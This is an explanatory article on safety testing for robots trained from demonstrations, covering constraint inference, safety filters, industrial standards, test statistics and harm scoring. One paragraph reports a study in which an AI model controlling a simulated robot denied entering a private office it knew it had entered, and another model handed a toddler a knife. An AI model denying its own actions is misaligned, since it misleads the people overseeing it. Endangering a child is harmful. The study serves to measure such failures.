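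A robot can spill coffee even when it follows the demonstrated path exactly. Suppose a person moves the cup 40 cm in one second, speeding up for the first half and slowing down for the second. This takes an acceleration of 1.6 m/s². Covering the same path in half a second takes four times as much, 6.4 m/s², and the coffee goes over the rim. A ProMP stores every motion on a time scale from 0 to 1, so the chosen duration determines the acceleration. Checking only the planned positions would not reveal this difference.

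The direction of an error also matters. A fingertip, for example, scrapes the table only if it passes too low. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) states that any deviation from the expert towards the unsafe side could break a constraint.

### Inferring a limit from a detour

A computer can sometimes work out what demonstrators were avoiding, even without a recorded spill or collision. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) reasoned in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* that if a person chose a less efficient path than necessary, the more efficient ones were probably forbidden.

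Suppose a person moves a cup between two points 40 cm apart on a desk, along a 50 cm path that bends 15 cm to one side. If the person took the shortest permitted path, then every shorter path, on either side, must cross something forbidden, perhaps a laptop.

The computer needs to be given the cost (here, path length), the start and goal, and a model of how the robot moves. It then:

1. generates many cheaper motions that the robot could physically perform
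2. divides the space into cells and marks those on the demonstrated paths as safe
3. looks for an arrangement of forbidden cells that blocks every cheaper motion

A small test with 25 cells had about 33.5 million possible arrangements of safe and unsafe cells. Four demonstrations around a U-shaped obstacle narrowed these to 256 when the computer used only the demonstrated paths, and to three when it also used the more efficient paths that were not demonstrated. More demonstrations could not have distinguished between those three, because each of the more efficient paths crossed either both of the uncertain cells or neither.

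Inference is much weaker where no demonstration went. Chou and colleagues proved that their method can identify with certainty only the outer layer of a forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the robot can move in one time step. A lower-cost path proves that a particular state is forbidden only if every other state on the path is safe, so the path has to enter the region and leave immediately. If the robot moves at most 1 cm per step, the method can't prove that anything deeper than 1 cm is forbidden. A complete outer layer would still be enough to keep the robot out, but the layer can have gaps, especially along straight edges. When the cost is path length, a straight demonstration provides no evidence of forbidden regions, since no path is shorter.

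A follow-up study, *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019), extended the inference to places nobody had demonstrated by assuming a shape for the limit. In one example, a seven-joint arm brings a person a cup without tilting it too far or coming too close. The researchers assumed that the permitted poses form a box, with a minimum and maximum for each of three position coordinates and three angles. To judge a new pose, the method looks for a box that fits the data and excludes the pose, then for one that fits the data and includes it. If only one search succeeds, the method labels the pose forbidden or permitted accordingly, and if both succeed, it labels the pose "unsure". With seven computer-generated demonstrations, the method recovered the true limits almost exactly.

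The extra reach depends on the assumed shape being right. There may be a second forbidden zone that no demonstrator had reason to avoid. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't reveal how many zones exist, and if the assumed shape is too simple, a pose rated safe may not be. A cautious planner would treat any pose it can't confirm is safe as forbidden. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that requests a few additional demonstrations chosen to be informative about the unknown limits.

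### When people do not take the cheapest path

All these inferences assume that demonstrators act almost optimally. Chou and colleagues tested this with people steering a car in a driving simulator. They treated any path with a cost below 90% of the demonstrated path's cost as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a path was forbidden fell linearly from one to zero. The resulting map had a larger error than any other in their experiments.

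In the desk example, a person might take the 50 cm path out of habit. Because the straight path is only 80% as long, the computer would then assign a probability of 1 to an obstacle, even though the desk is empty. A similar error occurred when a person demonstrated the cup task in virtual reality. The computer overestimated the forbidden range of one angle until a fifth demonstration included extreme values of that angle.

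Such mistakes make a robot too cautious, but the wrong cost function can also make the computer miss a real limit. People carry a full cup slowly, but if the cost function measures only path length, slow and fast motions along the same path score the same, and the computer can't infer a limit on acceleration. It would need a cost function that includes time, and a way to distinguish caution from the slowness of guiding a heavy arm by hand. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) notes that much of this research concerns hidden obstacles and forbidden regions.

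A correctly inferred limit may still not suit another robot. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found that the inference recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just those in which it has already happened. Those states depend on how the demonstrating system moves. A hand that approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 10 m/s² must start braking at least 5 cm from the wall. With the full cup, braking harder than 4.9 m/s² spills the coffee, so the hand must start braking 10 cm away. A boundary learned with an empty cup would be 5 cm too close to the wall for a full one.

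### Demonstrating what is nearly dangerous

A person can show the robot a limit directly instead of leaving the computer to infer it. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes SECURE, a system in which people provide examples of safe states and "near-dangerous" ones. Nobody has to be cut to teach the robot about a knife, because a person can hold an arm closer to the stationary robot than they would find acceptable while the computer records the position. If the near-dangerous states completely surround the dangerous ones, a robot that never enters them can't reach the danger, but a gap in the examples could leave a path to it.

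The computer trains a network h to be positive for safe states and negative for near-dangerous ones. During a run, it samples a batch of actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead and keeps those that satisfy the barrier condition. It uses their average if that is also safe, and otherwise the safe action closest to the average. If the batch contains too few safe actions, the computer samples more widely.

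In the knife task, a robot arm had to cut food while a person's arm was nearby. Yang and colleagues collected 450 safe and 450 near-dangerous states and ran each policy ten times. Behaviour cloning completed the task seven times and a more advanced imitation method eight times, but both endangered the person's arm in every run. SECURE completed the task nine times without a collision. Ten runs are few for a task with a knife, because a robot that cut someone in one run out of ten on average would still have about a 35% chance of cutting no one in ten runs.

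The researchers also tested SECURE in simulation, where an arm had to push a top-heavy block without toppling it. The more advanced imitation method toppled the block in 31.3% of runs, while SECURE never did and raised the success rate from 52.9% to 96.6%. But when the researchers gave it more than four safe examples for every near-dangerous one, the learned boundary became too permissive. They also report good results with up to half the labels wrong. This can't hold at one half if the errors are random and the dataset is balanced, because the labels would then carry no information.

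In a user study, twelve people tried SECURE on a task where the robot set down a cup of coffee while they reached for a book. Each participant first guided the arm through the task five times. The researchers then replayed the motion, paused it at four points, and asked the participant to show safe and unsafe arm positions and cup angles. The session took less than an hour.

The participants then worked beside robots trained on their own data, on everyone's data, or on a mixture of the two. They gave the highest ratings, 35.4 out of 42 for safety and 36.4 for perceived safety, to a policy trained on everyone's demonstrations with a safety boundary trained on their own. The differences were not statistically significant. With a shared boundary, one participant felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, while another found it too cautious.

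These ratings don't show how much the safety boundary helped, because the study had no version without one. Participants also taught the cup angles on a paused robot, so their examples could not include the effect of acceleration. A cup held at an angle that looks safe at rest may spill when the arm speeds up.

### Building safety into the demonstrations

Another option is to make the demonstrations safer. *MobileH2R* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a wheeled robot with an arm to take objects from people's hands. Training with real people would have been risky and expensive, so it used simulated people and a motion planner to generate the demonstrations. The planner had information that no real robot has, including where the person was about to move.

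To make its motions safer, the planner avoided the person's future positions as well as their current one, and it had to finish in front of the person, where they could see the robot. A robot that reaches round from behind can feel unsafe even if it touches nobody.

The policy learned to imitate these motions from camera data. In simulation, it touched the person in 10.9% of runs. When Wang and colleagues removed the avoidance of future positions from the demonstrations, contact rose to 16.1% and average success fell by 4 percentage points. When they instead removed the rule about the final position, contact rose to 19.8% and average success fell by 8 points. The final-position rule, meant largely to make people comfortable, therefore prevented more contact than the rule about future collisions, perhaps because a robot in front of a person doesn't have to reach around them.

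Even with both features, the robot touched someone in about one handover in nine. The contact rate does not distinguish a light brush of the sleeve from a hard blow to the chest. On a real robot, the policy completed 24 of 30 simple handovers and 19 of 30 difficult ones, in which people might sit down, walk downstairs or deliberately make the task harder. A comparison policy completed 12 and 9, respectively. These figures count completed handovers, not contacts, so they don't confirm the safety improvement outside simulation.

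### Predicting a spill that can no longer be stopped

Nakamura and colleagues used the Skittles policy to test a filter that can override any policy, or a person steering the robot. The filter includes a world model, a network that predicts how the camera view will change after each action. A classifier then gives each predicted state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if sweets have spilled. From these scores the computer estimates

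V(z) = the smaller of ℓ(z) and the highest V that any next action can reach

TAIL-Safe's Q also predicts the worst future score, but V is calculated for the best possible actions from now on. A negative V therefore means that the robot can no longer prevent the spill. In one simulated run, a robot pushed over two blocks while reaching for a third. V became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect the failure until step 28, when they had fallen.

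For the real robot, the researchers trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 of lifting the bag safely and 150 of spilling the sweets. The filter takes over when the policy's next action would bring V close to zero. It reduced the runs with a spill from 11 to 4 out of 15. In three of those four, the robot spilled a single sweet, and in the other it spilled 24% of the bag's contents. With a policy trained on safe demonstrations, the robot dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter.

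The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the similarity between the bags, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The filter has no formal guarantee and can prevent only outcomes that the world model can predict, so its training data must include some failures. Spilling sweets 150 times does little harm, but for knives and people, near-dangerous examples or simulated contact are more practical than real failures.

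### Dodging a person and resuming the task

A robot that swerves to avoid a person may leave the region where its motion was demonstrated. The Interactive Diffusion Policy (Son et al., November 2026) therefore combines avoidance with a recovery model trained on the robot's own swerves.

The policy uses camera images to choose a target for the hand. Sensors on the arm detect nearby objects through changes in an electric field. A low-level controller combines an acceleration towards the target with one away from the obstacle, which gets more weight as the obstacle gets closer. When the camera view becomes too unfamiliar, the recovery model predicts which actions would lead back to familiar views and steers the policy towards them.

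The sensors measured the distance to a metal test piece to within about 20 mm. With only a depth camera, the robot hit an object hidden behind its own arm and another made of clear glass, but it avoided both with the sensors.

The researchers collected recovery data by running partly trained policies while obstacles approached at unpredictable moments. The controller made the arm swerve, and a person guided it back whenever the policy got stuck. The researchers used these recordings to train the recovery model but not the policy.

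The robot's success rate was 91.3% with this training and 63.8% when it had learned only from the ordinary mistakes of partly trained policies. This is good evidence that recovery training should include the robot's own avoidance movements.

The success rate does not measure how often the robot avoids people, since every trial began after the swerve. The only evidence for avoidance is a few representative runs, with no contact rate. The controller also does not account for what the gripper is carrying. To move a cup 10 cm sideways in 0.3 seconds and stop there, an arm has to accelerate and brake at about 4.4 m/s², and even a little sloshing would spill the coffee.

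### What industrial standards limit

Some limits do not depend on the policy, so they still apply outside the demonstrated region. The main standards for industrial robots are ISO 10218-1, which covers the robot, and ISO 10218-2, which covers the complete installation. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains the 2025 editions, which became harmonised standards in the European Union on 7 September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them are legally presumed to meet the safety requirements the standards cover.

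An installation must have an emergency stop, a protective stop and a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s or less. For robots that work beside people, the options include monitoring speed and separation or limiting the force and pressure of any contact. The contact limits differ between a body part that is trapped and one that the robot pushes aside.

Pressure limits are especially important for sharp edges, because limiting the arm's force is not enough to make a knife safe. A force of 10 newtons produces a pressure of 0.1 N/mm² when spread over 1 cm², but 10 N/mm² on a blade edge with a contact area of 1 mm².

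A speed limit does not prevent spills either. An arm that stops from 250 mm/s in 0.05 seconds brakes at 5 m/s², just above the steady acceleration limit for the example cup. A protective stop that keeps the arm from hitting someone could still throw hot coffee over them. The new standards also require a normal stop, which should not release the load unintentionally, but coffee can spill even if the arm keeps hold of the cup.

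Many of the robots in these experiments would also fall outside the standard if people used them at home. ISO (2025) excludes household products, healthcare, and service robots to which the public has access. Even in a factory, ISO 10218-2 does not cover hazards from processing food, mounting an arm on a mobile platform, or handling inherently dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. It partly covers burns and sharp edges, in sections on hazardous substances, temperature and the shape of tools. An earlier specification for collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), also applied only to industrial systems, although ISO noted that its safety principles could be useful elsewhere.

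A home robot that adopted only the speed and contact limits could still scald someone. It could bring a full cup of hot liquid towards a person's face at 200 mm/s and tip it by 30° without exceeding the speed limit or touching them.

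## How to test a learned motion before it is executed

Limits on tilt or clearance only protect people if the robot's motion is checked against them, and the safest time to check is before the arm moves. If the model plans the whole trajectory, a computer can do most of the checking in seconds. A policy that acts step by step has to be run in simulation instead, and both kinds need real runs at the end. The easy, harmless tests should come first, so that they catch as many bad motions as possible before the real runs.

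### A pouring task, from plan to hot coffee

In an invented task, an arm picks up the cup from the spilling example, 8 cm wide with 2 cm of free rim, and empties it into a jug with a 10 cm opening. A person has recorded six demonstrations for the model, a ProMP, with the jug at the four corners of a 40 by 30 cm rectangle and at the midpoints of its long sides.

The tester first writes down the region of intended use. Here, the jug's centre may be anywhere in the rectangle, the table has the same height as in the demonstrations, the cup is no fuller than described, the arm starts from its usual pose, and nobody is within reach. It is easy to leave out a condition that matters. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, trained a grasping policy on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions on a table. It succeeded in about 65% of runs under ordinary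 conditions. When they changed the table's height by a few centimetres, success fell to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. A tester who listed only object positions would have missed the effect of table height.

Next, the tester chooses jug positions between the demonstrations, at the edge of the rectangle and beyond it. The two most remote positions inside the rectangle are 18 cm from the nearest demonstration. A position 10 cm outside the rectangle can be closer to a demonstration than that, so the tester needs positions both inside and outside. The tester uses the outside positions to check whether the robot refuses to pour or plans something dangerous, not to enlarge the region, because somebody will eventually put the jug there.

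The computer then plans the motion for each position without moving the arm. At 0.7 milliseconds per plan, the speed of the coffee robot's model, it could adapt the motion to every point on a 1 cm grid that extends 10 cm beyond the rectangle, 3,111 points in all, in about two seconds. The checks take longer, because the computer has to go through every plan moment by moment:

- **Joint limits.** Each planned angle must be within the joint's range, with a few degrees to spare because a real arm doesn't follow its plan exactly.
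- **Speed.** The change in each angle divided by the time step gives the joint's speed. The computer does the same for the hand, and again for acceleration.
- **Clearance.** From the joint angles, the computer works out where every part of the arm is, including the elbow and the cup, and measures the shortest distance to the table, the jug and anything else it knows about.
- **Tilt.** The cup must stay close enough to upright until it is over the jug.

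Checks must be close enough together in time that the hand can't pass through an object between them. A hand moving at 250 mm/s travels 2.5 mm in 10 milliseconds but 25 mm in 100, which is enough to pass through an upright spoon undetected. The required clearance must also exceed the combined errors that the plan leaves out. If the camera can misplace the jug by 5 mm and the arm can stray 3 mm from its path, a planned gap of 6 mm isn't safe because the errors can add up to 8 mm.

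For tilt, the tester needs a rule that includes acceleration. Let **u** be a vector of length 1 along the cup's axis, **a** the cup's acceleration, and **g** a vector of length 9.81 m/s² pointing straight up. The settled surface of the coffee is at right angles to **a** + **g**, so the angle to check is θ in

cos θ = **u** · (**a** + **g**) / |**a** + **g**|

The coffee reaches the rim when its surface slopes about 27° relative to the cup. Limiting the settled slope, θ, to 13° leaves room for the coffee to swing to twice that slope after a sudden start. The tester has to check separately for rhythmic shaking near the coffee's natural frequency, which this limit doesn't allow for. A cup that leans 10° while accelerating at 2 m/s² away from its low side has a θ of about 21.5°, so the plan fails, although a check of tilt alone would have passed it.

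The pour has to break this rule. One solution is to allow a larger angle only while the cup's lip is within 3 cm horizontally of the centre of the jug's opening. The opening has a radius of 5 cm, which leaves 2 cm for error.

The result is a map of where the plan passes the test. If it fails somewhere in the rectangle, the owner can record another demonstration there or shrink the region. Conkey and Hermans inspected ten drill poses at a time by eye, and a program can check thousands. The tester can also flag unusual targets, using the target's probability for a ProMP or a coverage score for a bilinear policy. All these checks miss objects that nobody entered into the computer's model of the table, such as a mug, because the program can't measure clearance to them.

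Simulation can include effects that a list of positions leaves out, such as motors that lag behind their commands, a cup that slips in the gripper, and contact with the jug. The tester simulates each position many times with different friction, weights and camera errors. Small balls can stand in for the coffee, though they don't slosh like a liquid. A motion that succeeds in simulation still needs further tests, since a simulation can predict success for grasps that fail in reality.

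The first real runs should be slow, with a hand on the emergency stop and a sealed cup that weighs as much as a full one. An empty cup would be a poorer test because it wouldn't show whether the arm sags under the full load. At a quarter of the speed, accelerations are one-sixteenth as large, so a motion that would spill coffee at full speed can look safe in a slow run. The tester therefore has to repeat the test at full speed, first with the sealed cup and then with an open cup of cold water, before anyone uses hot coffee.

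### When there is no plan to inspect

A simulator can record the path that a step-by-step policy takes. The computer then applies the same checks for joint limits, speed, clearance and tilt to the recording.

Simulating a policy is a weaker test than checking a plan. The ProMP's checked plan is the one the robot will try to follow, whereas a simulated rollout is one path the policy might take. A diffusion policy starts from random noise, so it can move differently the next time, even from an identical position. If it comes too close to the jug in 5% of runs from some position, twenty simulated runs from there have a 36% chance of missing the problem. In simulation, the policy also reacts to rendered images instead of real ones, and its small errors can compound differently than in the real world. Simulation is a good way to find bad motions with little effort, but it can't show that there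 are none.

If the policy predicts its actions in chunks, a computer can make a last check while the real robot runs. It can examine each chunk before the arm starts on it and reject a path into the jug, provided that the arm can still stop from where the previous chunk left it. At 250 mm/s, the arm moves 12.5 cm in half a second. It needs about 3 cm to stop if it brakes gently at 1 m/s², which the example cup can tolerate.

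Slow first runs also need more care with policies that use camera images. A ProMP can follow the same path at any speed, but slowing a camera-based policy changes the sequence of images it receives. If every demonstration was fast, the slow test may be outside the demonstrated region.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the robot pours cleanly ten times out of ten. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is pⁿ. For ten runs this falls to 5% when p is 74%, so ten clean runs support only the claim that the success rate is above 74%, at 95% confidence. In general, the lowest rate that n clean runs can support is

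p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, no failures | Success rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 74% |
| 50 | above 94% |
| 299 | above 99% |
| 2,995 | above 99.9% |
| 29,956 | above 99.99% |

At two minutes per pour, 299 runs take about ten hours, which is feasible, but the last row would take six weeks without a break. Even a 99% success rate may not be good enough for a machine that works all day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements, although a movement is not a whole task and most of the mistakes may be harmless.

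The test can also reject a robot that is safer than required. A robot that fails once in a thousand runs, a tenth of the allowed rate, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 runs. A tester who allows for one failure from the start needs 473 runs to support the same claim. The runs give weaker support if the tester decides to allow for a failure only after seeing it, or keeps adjusting the policy and restarting the test until some version passes. If ten versions each fail 1% of the time and are tested independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will complete 299 runs without a failure.

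The arithmetic holds only if the tester draws the runs at random from the region of use, in the proportions in which those situations will occur. Pouring 299 times with the jug in one place leaves the rest of the rectangle untested. Similarly, runs from a single afternoon with the same light and the same cup don't test other lighting or cups, even if the jug moves each time. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate over the region, so a robot could meet the 99% claim and still fail every time in a corner that contains 0.5% of the jug positions.

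Testing at deliberately distant points shows whether the robot can cope where its demonstrations help least, which is a different question from how often it succeeds overall. The coffee robot's ten validation positions were chosen this way. Its ten clean pours there after two demonstrations are better evidence of adaptability than ten pours at random positions would have been, but they don't support the 74% figure for the whole sheet. Nor do its nine spills after one demonstration imply a 90% failure rate in ordinary use. A tester of the pouring robot needs both random and distant positions and should report the two sets of results separately. The same caution applies to the monitored arm, which succeeded in all 50 real runs of its candy task. At best, those runs support a success rate above 94% for objects moved by no more than 5 cm and 30°.

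An older proposal aims to derive a confidence figure from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, imagine a hospital robot that lifts patients out of bed. An expert keeps giving demonstrations until the robot is confident enough that its policy is close to the best by the expert's standards. Because nobody has written those standards down, the computer samples many reward functions that could explain the demonstrations. It calculates how far the robot's policy falls short of the best policy under each function, then sorts the shortfalls.

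Suppose there are 100 independent samples and the owner wants a limit that the shortfall will stay under in 90% of cases. For 95% confidence in that limit, the method sorts the sampled shortfalls from smallest to largest and takes the ninety-fifth, because the ninetieth could be too low by chance. The teaching stops once that value is below an agreed margin.

An owner would know from this when to stop recording, which they can't learn by counting clean runs. But the result depends on which features the computer uses to build its reward functions. If spilled coffee isn't one of them, the calculated shortfall can be tiny even when the robot has spilled coffee on the floor. The method also needs a model of how the robot's actions change the world, and Brown and Niekum demonstrated it on a simulated navigation task, which is very different from lifting a patient.

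### Predicting failures without the robot

Researchers cannot run a real robot in every possible condition, so they have looked for ways to predict which conditions will cause problems. Majumdar and colleagues note that building an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new setting can take months. Their method, RoboART, edits photographs instead.

It starts with camera images from the beginning of ordinary runs. An image-editing model changes one thing in each, for example by adding a person beside the table, and a second model discards edits that don't match the instruction. As some runtime monitors do, the computer then uses the policy's own network to measure each edited image's average distance from the most similar training images. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the image counts as abnormal. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images above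 it matches the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35% here. The forecast is then

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images that count as abnormal

If 90 of 100 edited images are above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10%.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the forecasts in more than 500 real runs, with two grasping policies and twelve changes to the scene: three colours of light, three colours of table, four extra objects, a person close by, and a different table height. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual success were 0.8 and 0.7.

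They describe an error of 19 points as roughly within the noise of about 20 runs per condition. That is reasonable for a single condition, but too generous for an average over twelve. Even if the policy's true success rate were 50%, where the noise is greatest, chance alone would produce an average error of only about 9 points. So the forecasts for the first policy were about as accurate as the experiment could measure, while those for the second contained real mistakes. Using real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones didn't reduce the errors, which were 20 and 21 points, though there were only about 20 real photographs per condition, compared with 100 edited ones.

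The predictions were good enough to guide the choice of new demonstrations. The researchers recorded about 100 more in each of the three conditions where the first policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, a blue table and the changed table height). Success in those conditions rose two- to seven-fold. It also rose two- to five-fold with other colours of light and table, for which they had recorded no new demonstrations.

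Only one of the twelve conditions, table height, clearly changes the movement that the arm has to make. The other eleven mostly change how the scene looks, so they provide less evidence about a robot that has to reach unfamiliar positions. RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table height would be the first policy's worst problem or close to it, but a similar signal performed badly when Lee and Har moved objects in LIBERO-PRO. RoboART also uses only the first image of each run, so it can't detect a policy that drifts later or predict the effect of anything invisible, such as a heavier cup. It predicts success rates but not collisions or spills.

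Video world models go further and simulate the whole run. The policy receives an image and chooses an action, a video generator produces the images that should follow, and the policy acts on those. Google DeepMind's robotics team tested this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), comparing simulated results for eight versions of a policy on five tasks with more than 1,600 real runs. The simulations predicted which versions would do better, in both familiar and altered scenes. The team also used the videos to search for unsafe behaviour without risking real collisions. However, a correct ranking doesn't show how safe each policy is, and even the best of the eight may still knock over a jug.

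Newer evidence from a related use of video generators is a reason for caution. *FreeAct* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used generated videos to train a simulated robot for a new environment. The generator, which had not been adapted to the robot, often drew arms that bent in impossible ways. When the researchers used a standard method to work out the arm's movements from video and replayed them, the robot succeeded 58% of the time with real recordings and never with generated ones. Their own method focuses on the gripper's motion, which the videos showed more accurately, and it raised average success in the new environment from 2% to 57%.

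It reached only 8% on one of the five tasks. A milk carton stood almost directly under the gripper but slightly farther from the camera, and the generator misjudged the depth. Its videos showed the gripper dropping straight down, without the small forward movement needed for a real grasp. A world model with the same fault could show a successful grasp where the real fingers would land on top of the carton. Clearance is also difficult to check in a generated video, because a 1 cm gap may be smaller than the error in depth.

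The easiest way to predict how a general-purpose model will control a robot is to ask it what it would do, but Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found that the answers can be a poor guide. They tested five Claude models from Anthropic in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The scenarios were designed to bring out failures, so these aren't rates to expect in a home. The gap between the two tests is more important, because it shows that a model can know the right answer to a question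 about a knife and still fail to recognise the situation through a camera.

### Comparing two policies without fooling oneself

A tester often has to choose between two policies. In Jung and colleagues' mug task, the new bilinear policy succeeded in 51% of runs and the earlier one in 45%. With 100 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 6 points could easily be due to chance. If the true rates were 51% and 45%, a conventional test would need about 1,080 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

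Stopping a comparison of two robot policies as soon as one is clearly ahead saves runs, but with a conventional significance test it can produce false winners. If a researcher checks the results at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first that is significant at the 5% level, two equally good policies will yield a "winner" about 19% of the time. Adding twenty runs because the first fifty were nearly significant is a milder form of the same mistake.

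A sequential test lets the tester check the results after every run without this penalty. In a simple version, the tester runs policies A and B from the same jug position and ignores the pair if both succeed or both fail. The score starts at 1. The tester multiplies it by 1.5 each time only A succeeds and by 0.5 each time only B succeeds. If the policies are equally good, these two results are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test continues, so the tester can stop and declare A better as soon as the score reaches 20.

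Eight pairs in a row that favour A are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If one pair favours B, A needs ten pairs in its favour. The test ends quickly when the difference between A and B is large. If the difference is small, the tester can continue or give up without invalidating the statistics. Snyder and colleagues (2025) developed a more efficient sequential test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* for the small numbers of runs that are practical with real robots. Its stopping rule is designed to decide after nearly as few runs as possible while keeping the agreed limit on false winners.

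Policies need to be compared fairly, whatever stopping rule is used. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*. Their robot arm had to move a cup, but 30 of its 130 demonstrations taught it to let go in the wrong place, which toppled the cup. They compared several ways of removing this error. They tested every policy from the same 20 starting positions, which they marked using a template, and they removed the template so that no marks appeared in the camera images. They then judged the outcomes from video without knowing which policy was in control.

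The researchers couldn't easily alternate between policies, so they tested each one in a separate session, and they acknowledge that a gradual change in the equipment or surroundings could have favoured one of them. The policy they retrained without the bad demonstrations succeeded in 20 of 20 runs, and the one they edited instead succeeded in 18. The outcomes differed in only two pairs of runs. If the policies were equally good, both of those pairs would favour the retrained one a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show that retraining was better.

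Comparing rates of harm is even harder, because harm is usually rarer than failure. Under the same conventional assumptions, it takes about 2,300 runs of each policy to distinguish one that knocks something over in 2% of runs from one that does so in 1%. Simulation has an advantage here, as long as its collisions resemble real ones.

### A separate score for harm

A tester must record harm before comparing it. Mo and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge videos of their simulated robot, and their instructions to the model include a usable scale. GPT-5.5 scored each run from 0 to 4 on five aspects: approach, quality of contact, smoothness of movement, collisions with the surroundings, and final result. The collision score is separate from task success. The table's middle column summarizes their definitions, and its last column applies them to the pouring robot.

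| Score | Collisions with the surroundings | Pouring example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No obvious collision or unnecessary contact | The arm touches only the cup |
| 3 | Slight, brief scraping; nothing visibly moves | The cup brushes the jug's rim |
| 2 | Obvious contact that shifts or briefly obstructs something | The cup nudges the jug by 1 cm |
| 1 | Repeated collisions, or a clear push or drag | The arm drags the jug across the table |
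| 0 | A severe collision that topples or knocks away an object | The arm knocks the jug over |

A run that fills the jug but drags it across the table counts as a success with a collision score of 1, while a run that stops short without touching anything counts as a failure with a score of 4. The first run ranks higher by success rate alone, but an owner with a glass jug may well prefer the second.

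Mo and colleagues used the scores only to pick good runs for further training. For each task, they added up the five scores and chose up to five runs with the highest totals. They confirmed afterwards that all the selected runs had completed the task, but they don't report the collision scores. Adding up the scores is a problem for a safety test because high marks on other aspects can outweigh a collision. A run that knocks something over and gets 0 for collisions, but full marks on everything else, totals 16 out of 20 and ranks above a run with 3 on every aspect, which totals 15.

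Averaging collision scores over many runs hides how severe individual collisions were. An average of 3.8 could come from 80 runs with a perfect score of 4 and 20 with a score of 3, which means harmless scraping, or from 95 perfect runs and five severe collisions with a score of 0. The tester should therefore report how many runs received each score. If one of 100 random runs ends in a severe collision, the true rate could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence.

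The training results in *FreeAct* show why it is useful to distinguish failures that cause a mess from those that don't. Before adaptation, the robot's policy succeeded in 96% of runs in its original environment and 1.6% in the new one. It had learned to pinch thin edges, such as the rim of a bowl. When it tried the same pinch on a milk carton, it drove one finger into the carton and knocked it over. A policy that failed by not reaching the carton could have the same 1.6% success rate and leave nothing to clean up.

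The scale needs additions for pouring coffee. It has no separate entry for spills, and because it measures disturbance to objects, it can't properly record a hard blow to a person's hand. Video doesn't show force either. The tester can measure spills by weighing the coffee before and after. If 200 g left the cup and 188 g reached the jug, 12 g was spilled. For contact with people, the tester can use a dummy hand with a force sensor. Each measurement should have its own column and limit, so that a good result in one can't make up for a bad result in another. If cold water lands where a person's hand would be, the tester should record it as a scald, because the robot would have made the same movement with hot coffee.
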